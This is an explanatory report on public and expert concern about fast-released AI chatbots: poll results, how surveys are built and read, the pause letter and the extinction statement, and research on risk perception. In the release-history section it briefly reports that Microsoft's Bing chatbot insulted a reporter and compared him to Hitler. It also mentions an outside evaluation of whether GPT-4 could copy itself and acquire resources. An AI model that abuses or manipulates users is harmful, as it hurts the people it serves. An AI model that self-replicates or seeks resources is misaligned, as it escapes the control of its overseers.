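# Public and expert concern about rapidly released AI chatbots, and why people disagree about the risks

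## How chatbots came to be released so quickly, and how concern about them is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released the best known one, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and since then OpenAI and its rivals have released stronger ones at shorter and shorter intervals. Pollsters have asked the public how it feels about this, and researchers have asked AI experts how likely they think various harms are, including human extinction. The answers vary widely, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because the surveys differ in their questions, the groups they cover and how they summarise the answers.

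### What a chatbot is, and why a new one spreads within days

Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) describes such a model as a program that learns from vast amounts of text to read, write and converse. Roughly, engineers train the program by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

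A program trained only in this way continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. OpenAI (2022) described the extra training behind ChatGPT in its launch post. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI trained a second model on those rankings and used its scores to train the chatbot to give answers people preferred. OpenAI conceded that this stage of training had no "source of truth" to check answers against, and warned users at launch that ChatGPT sometimes produced plausible-sounding nonsense.

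Chatbot models run in data centres and people reach them through a web page or an app, so a company can release a new model without manufacturing or shipping anything. Once it switches models, the next message a user types goes to the new one. When OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to ChatGPT users in July 2026, Android Authority reported that they might take 24 hours to reach everyone. On 6 August, OpenAI said in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that it reached a billion people a week and that one of those models would become the default for free users that week, so they did not have to choose it or even notice the change.

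### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and asked users to report its faults. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com.

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, followed in February 2023 with a chatbot in its Bing search engine, at first for selected users only. WHYY reported in *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* that the chatbot repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. GeekWire reported that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose found his own exchange so unsettling that he could not sleep afterwards. In *The new Bing & Edge*, its post on the first week of testing, Microsoft attributed the trouble to chats of 15 or more questions, explaining that the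 model lost track of which question it was answering and tended to mirror the user's tone. Microsoft soon announced a limit of five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day.

OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The signatories also asked for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and ways of marking machine-made content.

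The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had counted 27,565 signatures on its letter by 5 May. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most eminent AI researchers, signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a few researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause covered the training of larger models, but not products already on the market or most AI research. People often misremember the letter as a demand to withdraw chatbots. The FAQs also acknowledged that someone had maliciously added false names before publication, and that some real signatories agreed only in part.

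Some people who were also worried about AI criticized the letter. Popular Science, in *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, reported that critics thought the signatories had missed the point. The institute was accused of feeding hype and neglecting present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and it replied that both sets of harms deserved work. The leading companies did not heed the letter's call, as CyberScoop noted when the institute launched a later campaign.

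On 30 May 2023, two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories asked for no particular law, pause or test. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says the purpose was to open up discussion and let experts see how many of their colleagues shared the worry. Because the statement proposed no policy, people who would never have agreed on one could sign it. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as the heads of companies building the technology, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

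In July 2023, more than 1,370 people, including company founders and academics, signed an opposing letter declaring that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025, more than 850 public figures, again including Hinton and Bengio, called for a slowdown in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellect (Davies, 2025).

### The case for releasing early, and the case against

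Releases have since become much more frequent. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, repeats a count from a graphic on the social network X: OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. "Major" has no fixed definition, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction is hard to dispute. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed about an hour later, Willison (2026) noted on his weblog that day. Another company had released Grok 4.7 the day before. Anthropic's previous flagship was only a few weeks old, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). By 23 November, OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6.2 Sol to paying ChatGPT users, MacRumors (2026) reported.

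Releases are unevenly spaced, and some come in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a group of trusted partners in June 2026 and opened it to ChatGPT users the following month. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a lull in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Outsiders' first explanation for the quick releases is competition. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*, presented OpenAI's September releases as a counter to Anthropic's. Siegler remarks that the companies in the race do not like to call it one in public. But in the safety section of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI warned that racing could lower safety standards and speed up AI development, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launch. It also hired forecasters with good track records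 to predict how different launch plans would affect competition, and they expected a further six-month delay to slow the race. OpenAI launched anyway, describing its decision as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

Companies publicly justify these releases as a way to learn from deployment. OpenAI called ChatGPT a step in "iterative deployment", in which faults that users find in one model inform the safeguards of the next, and OpenAI (2023) later reported using feedback from ChatGPT's users to improve GPT-4. Microsoft said during the Bing chatbot's first week that such a product "can't be done solely in the lab", and in May Microsoft (2023) still credited the early preview with the chatbot's success.

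The Bing episode supports both sides. Users exposed the fault within days and Microsoft limited it soon afterwards, which is how the method should work. But the fault appeared after fifteen questions, so it is not obvious that finding it required testers in 169 countries, and the users who found it had not expected the chatbot to insult them.

Critics object that testing and rules cannot keep up. The signatories of the pause letter wanted developers to establish first that a powerful system's effects would be positive and its risks manageable. The outside group that checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, for example, worked with early versions and never had the one OpenAI released. As late as August 2026, Siegler found no formal agreement to slow down, and the White House's scheme for vetting frontier models before wide release was still a plan. A company can reply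 that no regulator could write sensible rules for a product nobody has used. That is a fair point about ordinary faults, but a weaker one about harms that cannot be corrected after they happen.

### Four things a survey can measure

A list of signatures shows that some people hold a view, but not what share of people hold it. Nobody knows how many researchers read the pause letter and declined to sign, so comparing 27,565 names with 1,370 doesn't measure the balance of opinion. Measuring that requires a survey, and surveys about AI use at least four kinds of question.

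- Concern is a feeling. A typical question is: "Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or about equally both?"
- A judgement of harm against benefit is a belief about how things will turn out on balance. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey by the Pew Research Center, asked whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative.
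- A probability is a number attached to a defined event: "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future?" Researchers call that event an existential catastrophe, and informally call a person's answer their P(doom).
- A policy preference concerns what somebody should do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts when "we should build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists). The options ran from never to as fast as possible.

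Headlines often confuse different measures of concern. The press release for the extinction statement cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI "threatens humanity's future". A respondent who thinks the chance of disaster is one in fifty may well agree that there is a threat, so the 61% is not an estimate of that chance. Pew asks whether AI is advancing too quickly, and people who say it is don't necessarily support a particular law.

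The four don't always go together in one person. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement, but none of them appears among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, and their companies went on building stronger models. That could be called hypocrisy, but someone who thought the risk serious and a pause unworkable would do the same, as would someone who expected less careful rivals to continue regardless. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may want a complete halt because the expected number of deaths is still very large.

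### Who answered, and what the summary hides

In a probability sample, each member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew recruits its panel largely by drawing home addresses at random, so it can present the answers of 5,119 adults as an estimate for the whole country. An opt-in panel, which is cheaper and faster, consists of people who signed themselves up to take surveys, often for small rewards. Firms weight the answers so that traits such as age, sex and education match the census, but weighting cannot correct for a difference nobody measured. People who volunteer for online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than other people are.

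The margin of error describes chance variation in a random sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is one half, that is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 1.4 points for 5,119, though weighting makes the true figure somewhat larger. The margin on a change between two polls is wider than on either alone, at about 4.4 points for two polls of 1,000. The formula covers only chance in selection, so surveying more people does not correct for a badly worded question or a change in the question between polls. For example, Pew's figure for American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but in 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" one, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots.

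Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the other 979 had split evenly, the figure for everyone invited would be about 53%, but nobody knows how they would have split. Survey results suffer from non-response bias when the people who don't reply hold different views from those who do. A low response rate makes this bias possible but doesn't prove it. Field also didn't choose whom to invite at random. Most invitations went to authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and most of his safety researchers, perhaps ten people in all, came through a single fellowship programme.

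Someone then has to turn the answers into one number. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are, and the median is the middle answer when they are put in order. The choice between them hardly comes up for most poll questions, but it matters a lot for probabilities of catastrophe because experts' answers span nearly the whole scale. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, at effectively zero. If nine experts answer 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 99%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. Without the 99% answer, the mean drops below 6%, while the median drops only to 3.5%. A journalist could truthfully report of the original nine that the typical expert puts the risk at 5%, that experts put it at 16% on average, or that seven in nine put it at 10% or less.

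## How worried the public is

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Roser (2026) reported these figures in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for Our World in Data.

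### The rise since 2021

Pew first asked the question in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At that time, 37% were more concerned than excited, and they outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. The ratio is now more than five to one. (The share who gave the middle answer in 2026 was also 37%, by coincidence.) The share who are more concerned has risen by 15 points, which is far too much to be explained by chance in who was selected for the surveys.

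However, Pew changed the question's wording between 2021 and 2026. In 2021 it gave a short definition, with recognising speech or pictures as examples, and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". By 2026 it asked only about AI. The answer options stayed the same, and Pew treats the results as one trend, as Roser notes. But people who had just read about speech recognition probably pictured something less threatening than people do now. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans in February 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. So part of the rise may come from people judging a different thing, rather than judging the same thing more harshly. That doesn't make the rise unreal, because the technology changed too, and a question about AI in daily life should pick that up.

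Our World in Data says long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, and names two repeated surveys by the polling firm YouGov among the exceptions. In one, YouGov asks working Americans how worried they are that machines will take over their jobs. In the other, it asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Unlike Pew's question, neither measures concern about AI in general. Pew's first and last results alone, however, can't show whether concern rose steadily or jumped.

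Pew's samples also miss most of the people it approaches. Gottfried and colleagues report that 87% of the panel members Pew contacted took part in its survey of 17 to 23 February 2026. But only 12% of people had responded to the surveys Pew uses for recruitment, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active by February. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. This leaves room for non-response bias, which Pew's stated margin of error of 1.6 points doesn't cover.

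### Too fast, and in whose hands

In the same February survey, Pew asked 5,119 adults about the pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure.

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question from 24 to 28 September. They came from a panel that NORC recruits by probability sampling, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 27% answered "about right".

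Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% aren't directly comparable, because Pew let people say they weren't sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for about 99% of respondents. Among Pew's respondents who gave a definite view, 75% said "too quickly" (63 out of 84), against about 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Perhaps unsure people mostly choose "about right" when they aren't offered a "not sure" option, or perhaps some opinions softened in the seven months between the polls. The two polls aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. In both, hardly anyone said AI was moving too slowly.

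Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. Those who chose "stop" were not necessarily asking for a permanent ban, because the option applied only until safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

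Quinnipiac's pollsters also found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Mentioning a slowdown does little to test that support, because 77% had just said they wanted development to slow down or stop. A harder test would mention a drawback that people want to avoid. AP-NORC came closer to this by asking how important various government aims were. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. However, respondents could rate every aim highly, so they didn't have to choose between them.

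Americans want the government to keep AI under control, but few trust either the government or the companies that would have to slow AI down. In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as two years before. Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government, and 8% in the companies. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the companies' leaders, 45% said they did not trust them at all, and another 29% said not so much.

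### How much depends on the wording

Roser compared Pew's June result with four other American surveys from 2026, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults in March, Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 in May, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 in June and July, and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 in October for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

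The positive share varied far more than that agreement suggests, and it was small where people could choose a middle answer. Only 9% gave the positive answer in each of Pew's and Gallup's surveys. Quinnipiac made people choose between more good and more harm, and 34% chose more good. The pattern also appears if one adds Pew's February questions and Quinnipiac's newer poll:

| What people judged | Negative | Middle | Positive | Unsure or no opinion | Source |
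|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern or excitement about AI in daily life, June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | – | Pew, in Roser |
| AI's impact on society over 20 years, February 2026 | 40% | 31% | 16% | 13% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| AI's impact on them personally over 20 years, February 2026 | 31% | 27% | 23% | 19% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| More harm or more good in their day-to-day lives, September 2026 | 53% | not offered | 34% | 13% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

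From the top row to the bottom one, the negative share hardly changes, but the positive share nearly quadruples. A middle answer therefore seems to draw mostly on people who would otherwise lean positive. This is plausible because "excited" is a strong word for feelings about a handy tool, whereas "concerned" is a mild one, so a person who finds AI moderately useful may choose "both equally". But Pew and Quinnipiac asked about different things (a feeling, and a balance of good and harm) and used separate samples. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to split a single sample at random and offer that answer to only one half. Researchers call a change in answers that comes from how a question is asked, rather than what it asks about, a framing effect.

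People are also more pessimistic about society than about their own lives. In February, negative answers exceeded positive ones by 24 points for society, but by only 8 for the respondent's own life. A headline about this poll could describe Americans as strongly or only slightly pessimistic, depending on which question it cited.

From 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 American adult citizens a list of words for how they felt about advances in AI and let them tick as many as applied. The most common choice was "cautious" (54%), followed by "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). The difference between that 47% and Pew's 52% doesn't show that concern changed between spring and summer, because Pew asked respondents to weigh concern against excitement and YouGov did not.

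Roser left YouGov's poll out of his comparison, along with every other poll that relied on an opt-in panel, because such polls can be badly wrong. He cites one in which a fifth of Americans under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% of that age group said so.

Careless answering could produce an error of that kind. If 30% of the young people in an opt-in poll tick boxes at random to collect a small reward, half of those careless respondents will appear to agree with a yes-or-no question, so a belief that nobody holds would show up at 15%. When the public is evenly split, the same carelessness has no effect, because random answers are evenly split too. Opt-in polls are therefore riskiest for measuring rare and extreme views, and weighting doesn't remove the error. They are more useful for tracking one question over time, provided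 the panel and its share of careless members stay about the same.

### Concerned about extinction, or expecting it?

A 2026 Quinnipiac University poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

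In the poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could potentially wipe out humanity. This is often misread as 73% thinking it probably will, but respondents weren't asked that. People can be concerned enough about a house fire to buy a smoke alarm while thinking one very unlikely in any given year. The question also includes the hedges "could" and "potentially", so a person can report a good deal of concern without expecting the event. Roser's statement that 73% believe there is a risk is closer, but the question was about concern, not belief.

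The first source of ambiguity is the word "concerned". A contributor to *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained about this in a similar YouGov question. Respondents may take into account how probable the outcome is, or they may report only how terrible it would be. In the second case, even someone who thinks the outcome has almost no chance of happening would naturally answer "very concerned".

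British polls contain some direct evidence that concern about AI can rise without more people expecting human extinction. YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults about the likelihood of human extinction. 79% called it unlikely and 12% didn't know, which leaves about 9% who thought it likely. A year later, after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, YouGov found that the share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival had risen by 10 points, but the share expecting an extinction event in their lifetime was still 9–11%. That question covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, so the share who expected AI to cause it in their lifetime can't have been larger. Some people may have thought it likely at a later date.

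The severity of the outcome described in a poll question may also affect the answers. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about AI "ending the human race", which is worse than a potential threat to survival, and 46% were concerned (18% very and 28% somewhat). Another 10% said it was impossible. YouGov was repeating an earlier poll, but had reworded the question so that it no longer assumed AI could end humanity, and no longer asked it after a question about pausing AI research. The results hardly changed, even though either revision could plausibly have affected them.

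YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73% may differ because the polls were taken three years apart, asked about different outcomes, or recruited respondents differently. Time alone seems a poor explanation, because neither liberals nor conservatives reached 73% when YouGov asked again in 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity.

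Asking for a probability would distinguish between people who give the same answer in these polls. Three respondents might all say they are "somewhat concerned" but put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, 5% and 60%. Only the third thinks extinction is likely. The question needs a date because the chance of extinction in the next ten years is different from the chance that it ever happens. The public's answers would also be in the same units that researchers use for experts. However, some people say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea, and few have any practice in telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% one. It would be sensible to ask the same people both questions and see what probability a typical "very concerned" person has in mind.

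When Quinnipiac's September poll asked which danger worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents (programs that take actions by themselves) doing so, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. Respondents had to pick one, so the 33% leaves out people who fear autonomous AI but worry more about human misuse. CBS News didn't force the choice, and found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

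### Britain, and the trouble with comparing countries

Britons appear about as concerned as Americans that AI could eventually threaten humanity. YouGov polled 1,287 British adults in December 2025 and found that 75% were concerned about this, close to Quinnipiac's American figure. However, 29% of Britons were very concerned, compared with 38% of Americans. That difference is suggestive at best, because YouGov ran its poll nine months before Quinnipiac's, worded the question differently, and surveyed people online.

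Britons sound much more cheerful when asked about chatbots instead of AI's ultimate effects. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. They found that 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% felt both. In Pew's survey, many of these people would presumably have chosen the middle answer. The 77% in Britain and the 9% in the United States therefore don't contradict each other, and they don't show that Britons are eight times as enthusiastic.

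Enock and Margetts also asked people to rate chatbots and similar models on a scale from 0 (they will do more harm than good) to 100 (they will do more good than harm). The mean was 56.7, slightly on the positive side. Between 63% and 71% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information on elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health, but only 38% did for advice on personal relationships. Respondents generally trusted chatbots less than experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers, television and social media.

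Enock and Margetts acknowledge a limitation in their sample. They recruited through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and matched the sample to the country only by age, sex and region. About 93% of participants had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Those who used one at least weekly scored about 19 points higher on the slider than other people of the same age, sex, education and politics.

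Regular users made up about 68% of the Prolific sample, but 35% of the public in the Ipsos survey. Cutting their share by 33 percentage points should lower the mean by about 0.33 × 19, or 6 points, to somewhere near 50. On that estimate, the British public is evenly divided, and the mild optimism comes from who signed up. The correction is crude because it relies on Prolific's regular users thinking like regular users elsewhere. A later poll, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, also found half of Britons using AI every week, which would call for a smaller adjustment. Still, the correction is large enough that this survey alone can't show that Britons are optimistic about AI.

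Other British surveys lean negative. When the ONS, Britain's official statistics office, asked adults in June 2026 how AI might improve their lives, 29% mentioned better access to learning or education, 25% an easier job and 21% easier household tasks. About 41% thought AI couldn't have any positive impact on their lives. Much larger shares named harms, with 81% saying AI would make it hard to tell whether news is fake and 77% mentioning the use of personal data without consent. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was growing.

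These results may differ from Enock and Margetts's as much because of what people were asked about as because of who was sampled. Respondents have used chatbots, and most found them useful, whereas "AI" also covers layoffs, surveillance and whatever is in the news. An earlier British survey that asked specifically about large language models, which Enock and Margetts cite, found the same mixture, with 63% calling them beneficial and 47% concerned. Pew's 52% and the Prolific sample's 70% can't show which country's public is more worried, because the surveys asked different questions about different things, in different seasons, and recruited their samples differently.

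### How use and worry can rise together

Americans have taken up chatbots while growing more worried about AI. The share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 34% in early 2025. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found 44% using it, though they asked a slightly different question. About a quarter of adults now use a chatbot every day. Since 2021, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI has risen from 37% to 52%.

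People can worry about chatbots and still use them, though regular users tend to worry less. In the British data, Enock and Margetts estimate that a regular user's odds of being worried are 0.35 times those of an otherwise similar person who uses chatbots rarely or never. These odds are the chance of being worried divided by the chance of not being worried. If 83% of people who use chatbots rarely or never were worried, their odds would be 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9. Multiplying by 0.35 gives odds of 1.7 for regular users, which means 63% of them would be worried.

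Total worry can rise as chatbot use spreads, even if users are less worried than non-users. In a hypothetical example, 20% of people use chatbots at first, and 40% of users and 60% of non-users are worried, which comes to 56% overall. Later, half the population uses them, and events have made both groups more worried by 10 points. Now 50% of users and 70% of non-users are worried, or 60% overall. The spread of use held the total down, but the increase within each group outweighed it. Using chatbots also may not explain the whole difference between users and non-users, because people who were less worried to begin with were probably more willing to try one.

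People also judge their own use of AI and its effect on society by different standards. Gottfried and colleagues found that 61% of American chatbot users said chatbots helped their productivity, while only 9% said chatbots hurt it. Someone can find chatbots useful and still expect AI to spread false news or put her neighbours out of work. If she stopped using them, she would lose the benefit and do almost nothing to reduce the harm.

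Some people also use AI without much choice. In the same survey, 60% of Americans said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, more than the 49% who use chatbots. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, where an employer may require them or workers may need them to keep up with colleagues.

Worry keeps some people from using chatbots and leads others to limit their use of AI. Of the Americans who don't use chatbots, 54% gave concern about their personal information as a major reason and 45% gave distrust of the answers, though the most common major reason was lack of interest, at 60%. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (July 2026) reported that 42% of people in its British study deliberately limited how much AI they used, largely because of privacy and security. Polls that record only whether people use chatbots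 don't distinguish these people from enthusiastic users.

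## What makes people more or less worried

People who use the same chatbots differ considerably in how much they worry about AI. Some of this difference is associated with age, sex, political party and experience with chatbots. People also generally find some kinds of hazard more worrying than others, and psychologists had examined why in research on older technologies long before ChatGPT.

### Dread and the unknown

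The American psychologist Paul Slovic set out the main findings in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards, including nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles, on qualities such as how much control a person has over the danger and how well scientists understand it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarize most of them in two scores. The first, dread, is high when people feel unable to control a hazard, when a single accident could kill many people, and when the people in danger aren't the ones who benefit. The second, unfamiliarity, is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe or poorly understood, or when its harm is delayed.

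The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths more closely. College students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic didn't conclude that the public was simply wrong. A count of expected deaths leaves out whether people chose the danger and whether an accident could be controlled, and people can reasonably care about both.

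A chatbot on a phone should score low on dread, since people open it by choice and can close it. Advanced AI in general is much closer to the hazards that Slovic's respondents dreaded. Ordinary people have no control over how companies develop it, the worst outcome would kill everyone, and those who lose their jobs to it may not share in the profits. Both are unfamiliar, because chatbots are only a few years old, even their developers can't fully explain why a model gave a particular answer, and a harm such as the loss of writing skills would appear slowly. The difference in dread may be why most Britons can be enthusiastic about chatbots while most also tell pollsters that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

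Brauner and colleagues applied a similar rating method to AI in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate the likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value of 71 statements about what AI might do in future. The statements covered areas from medical care to warfare. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for nearly all the variation in the overall value ratings, while perceived likelihood had no clear relation to them. This fits Slovic's view that people don't judge a technology mainly by estimating probabilities. It is weaker support for his two scores, because a high risk rating could reflect dread, unfamiliarity or neither.

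The American trend also suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main cause of worry, because worry didn't fade as people heard more about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults had heard a lot about AI by 2026, up from 26% in 2022. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

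Each new release may make AI unfamiliar again, or people who learn more about AI may also learn how bad the worst outcome would be. But if these explanations let the theory fit both a rise and a fall in worry, the trend is not evidence for it. A better test would be to have the same people rate AI for dread and newness every year and see which rating changes with their concern.

### Which failures people notice

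Slovic's respondents rated hazards from a list, but people who have to think of the dangers themselves tend to miss the ones they can't see. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) found this in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, a survey of 960 Americans recruited through Prolific, mostly in August 2025. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about Waso, a chatbot the researchers invented so that opinions of ChatGPT wouldn't affect the answers. The scenarios illustrated 12 kinds of failure, many of them taken from reported incidents, and eight specialists checked whether each scenario fitted its kind.

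The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions. In the shorter version, a participant might read that she was cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and had asked Waso for a recipe. She then had to say what could go wrong. In the longer version, she also read that Waso had suggested a recipe containing nuts. Participants in both groups then named a possible consequence and rated how likely it was.

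Participants who had to come up with a failure mostly named ones that a user can see on the screen. About 28% of their answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27% mentioned made-up information. Very few mentioned malicious use or the way companies collect and use data, although Li and colleagues had written scenarios about both. People who didn't use generative AI brought up data collection more often, and one said the technology was "built on the theft of intellectual properties". Perhaps some people avoid chatbots because of data collection, which would leave users who think about it less.

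However, when Pew asked directly, roughly seven in ten Americans said AI would make their personal information less secure, Gottfried and colleagues report. So people may share a worry that they wouldn't bring up on their own. A poll with fixed answers can make a worry look more prominent in people's minds than it is, while an open question can miss many people who would agree with it if asked.

The situation affected people's answers more than the type of failure did. In one scenario, Waso wrongly says that no African country's name begins with K. Li and colleagues class both this and the nut recipe as failures of common sense, but participants who read about the recipe worried about bodily injury, while those who read about the countries worried about false beliefs and loss of trust. Participants also named much the same consequences whether or not they had read what went wrong. They seem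 to have mostly considered what was at stake for the user, which doesn't require knowing how a chatbot fails.

Participants overwhelmingly judged the failures and consequences likely. Earlier work by Tolsdorf and colleagues, which Li and colleagues discuss, had found that people thought most chatbot risks unlikely, apart from misinformation and unhelpful answers. Li and colleagues suspect that their scenarios made the risks easier to relate to, which would be a framing effect. The questions may also have contributed, because people asked to name something that could go wrong will usually pick something fairly likely.

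Physical harms were the exception, since participants tended to rate injury and death as less likely than other consequences. Still, one participant who had asked chatbots for recipes before would not do so for the friend with the allergy, because a mistake "could be life and death". Like Slovic's respondents, this participant was responding to the severity of the outcome more than to its probability.

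Participants were asked to say in their own words who should deal with the potential harms, and they could name more than one party. Governments or regulators were named by 49% and AI companies by 47%, while only 12% mentioned users and 7% the general public. Some 30% wanted several parties to share the work. Participants often thought that the companies were best placed to act because they had built the technology, but that governments had to hold them to account. In another survey that Li and colleagues cite, David and colleagues found that Americans assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations, so opinion on the companies' share seems less settled.

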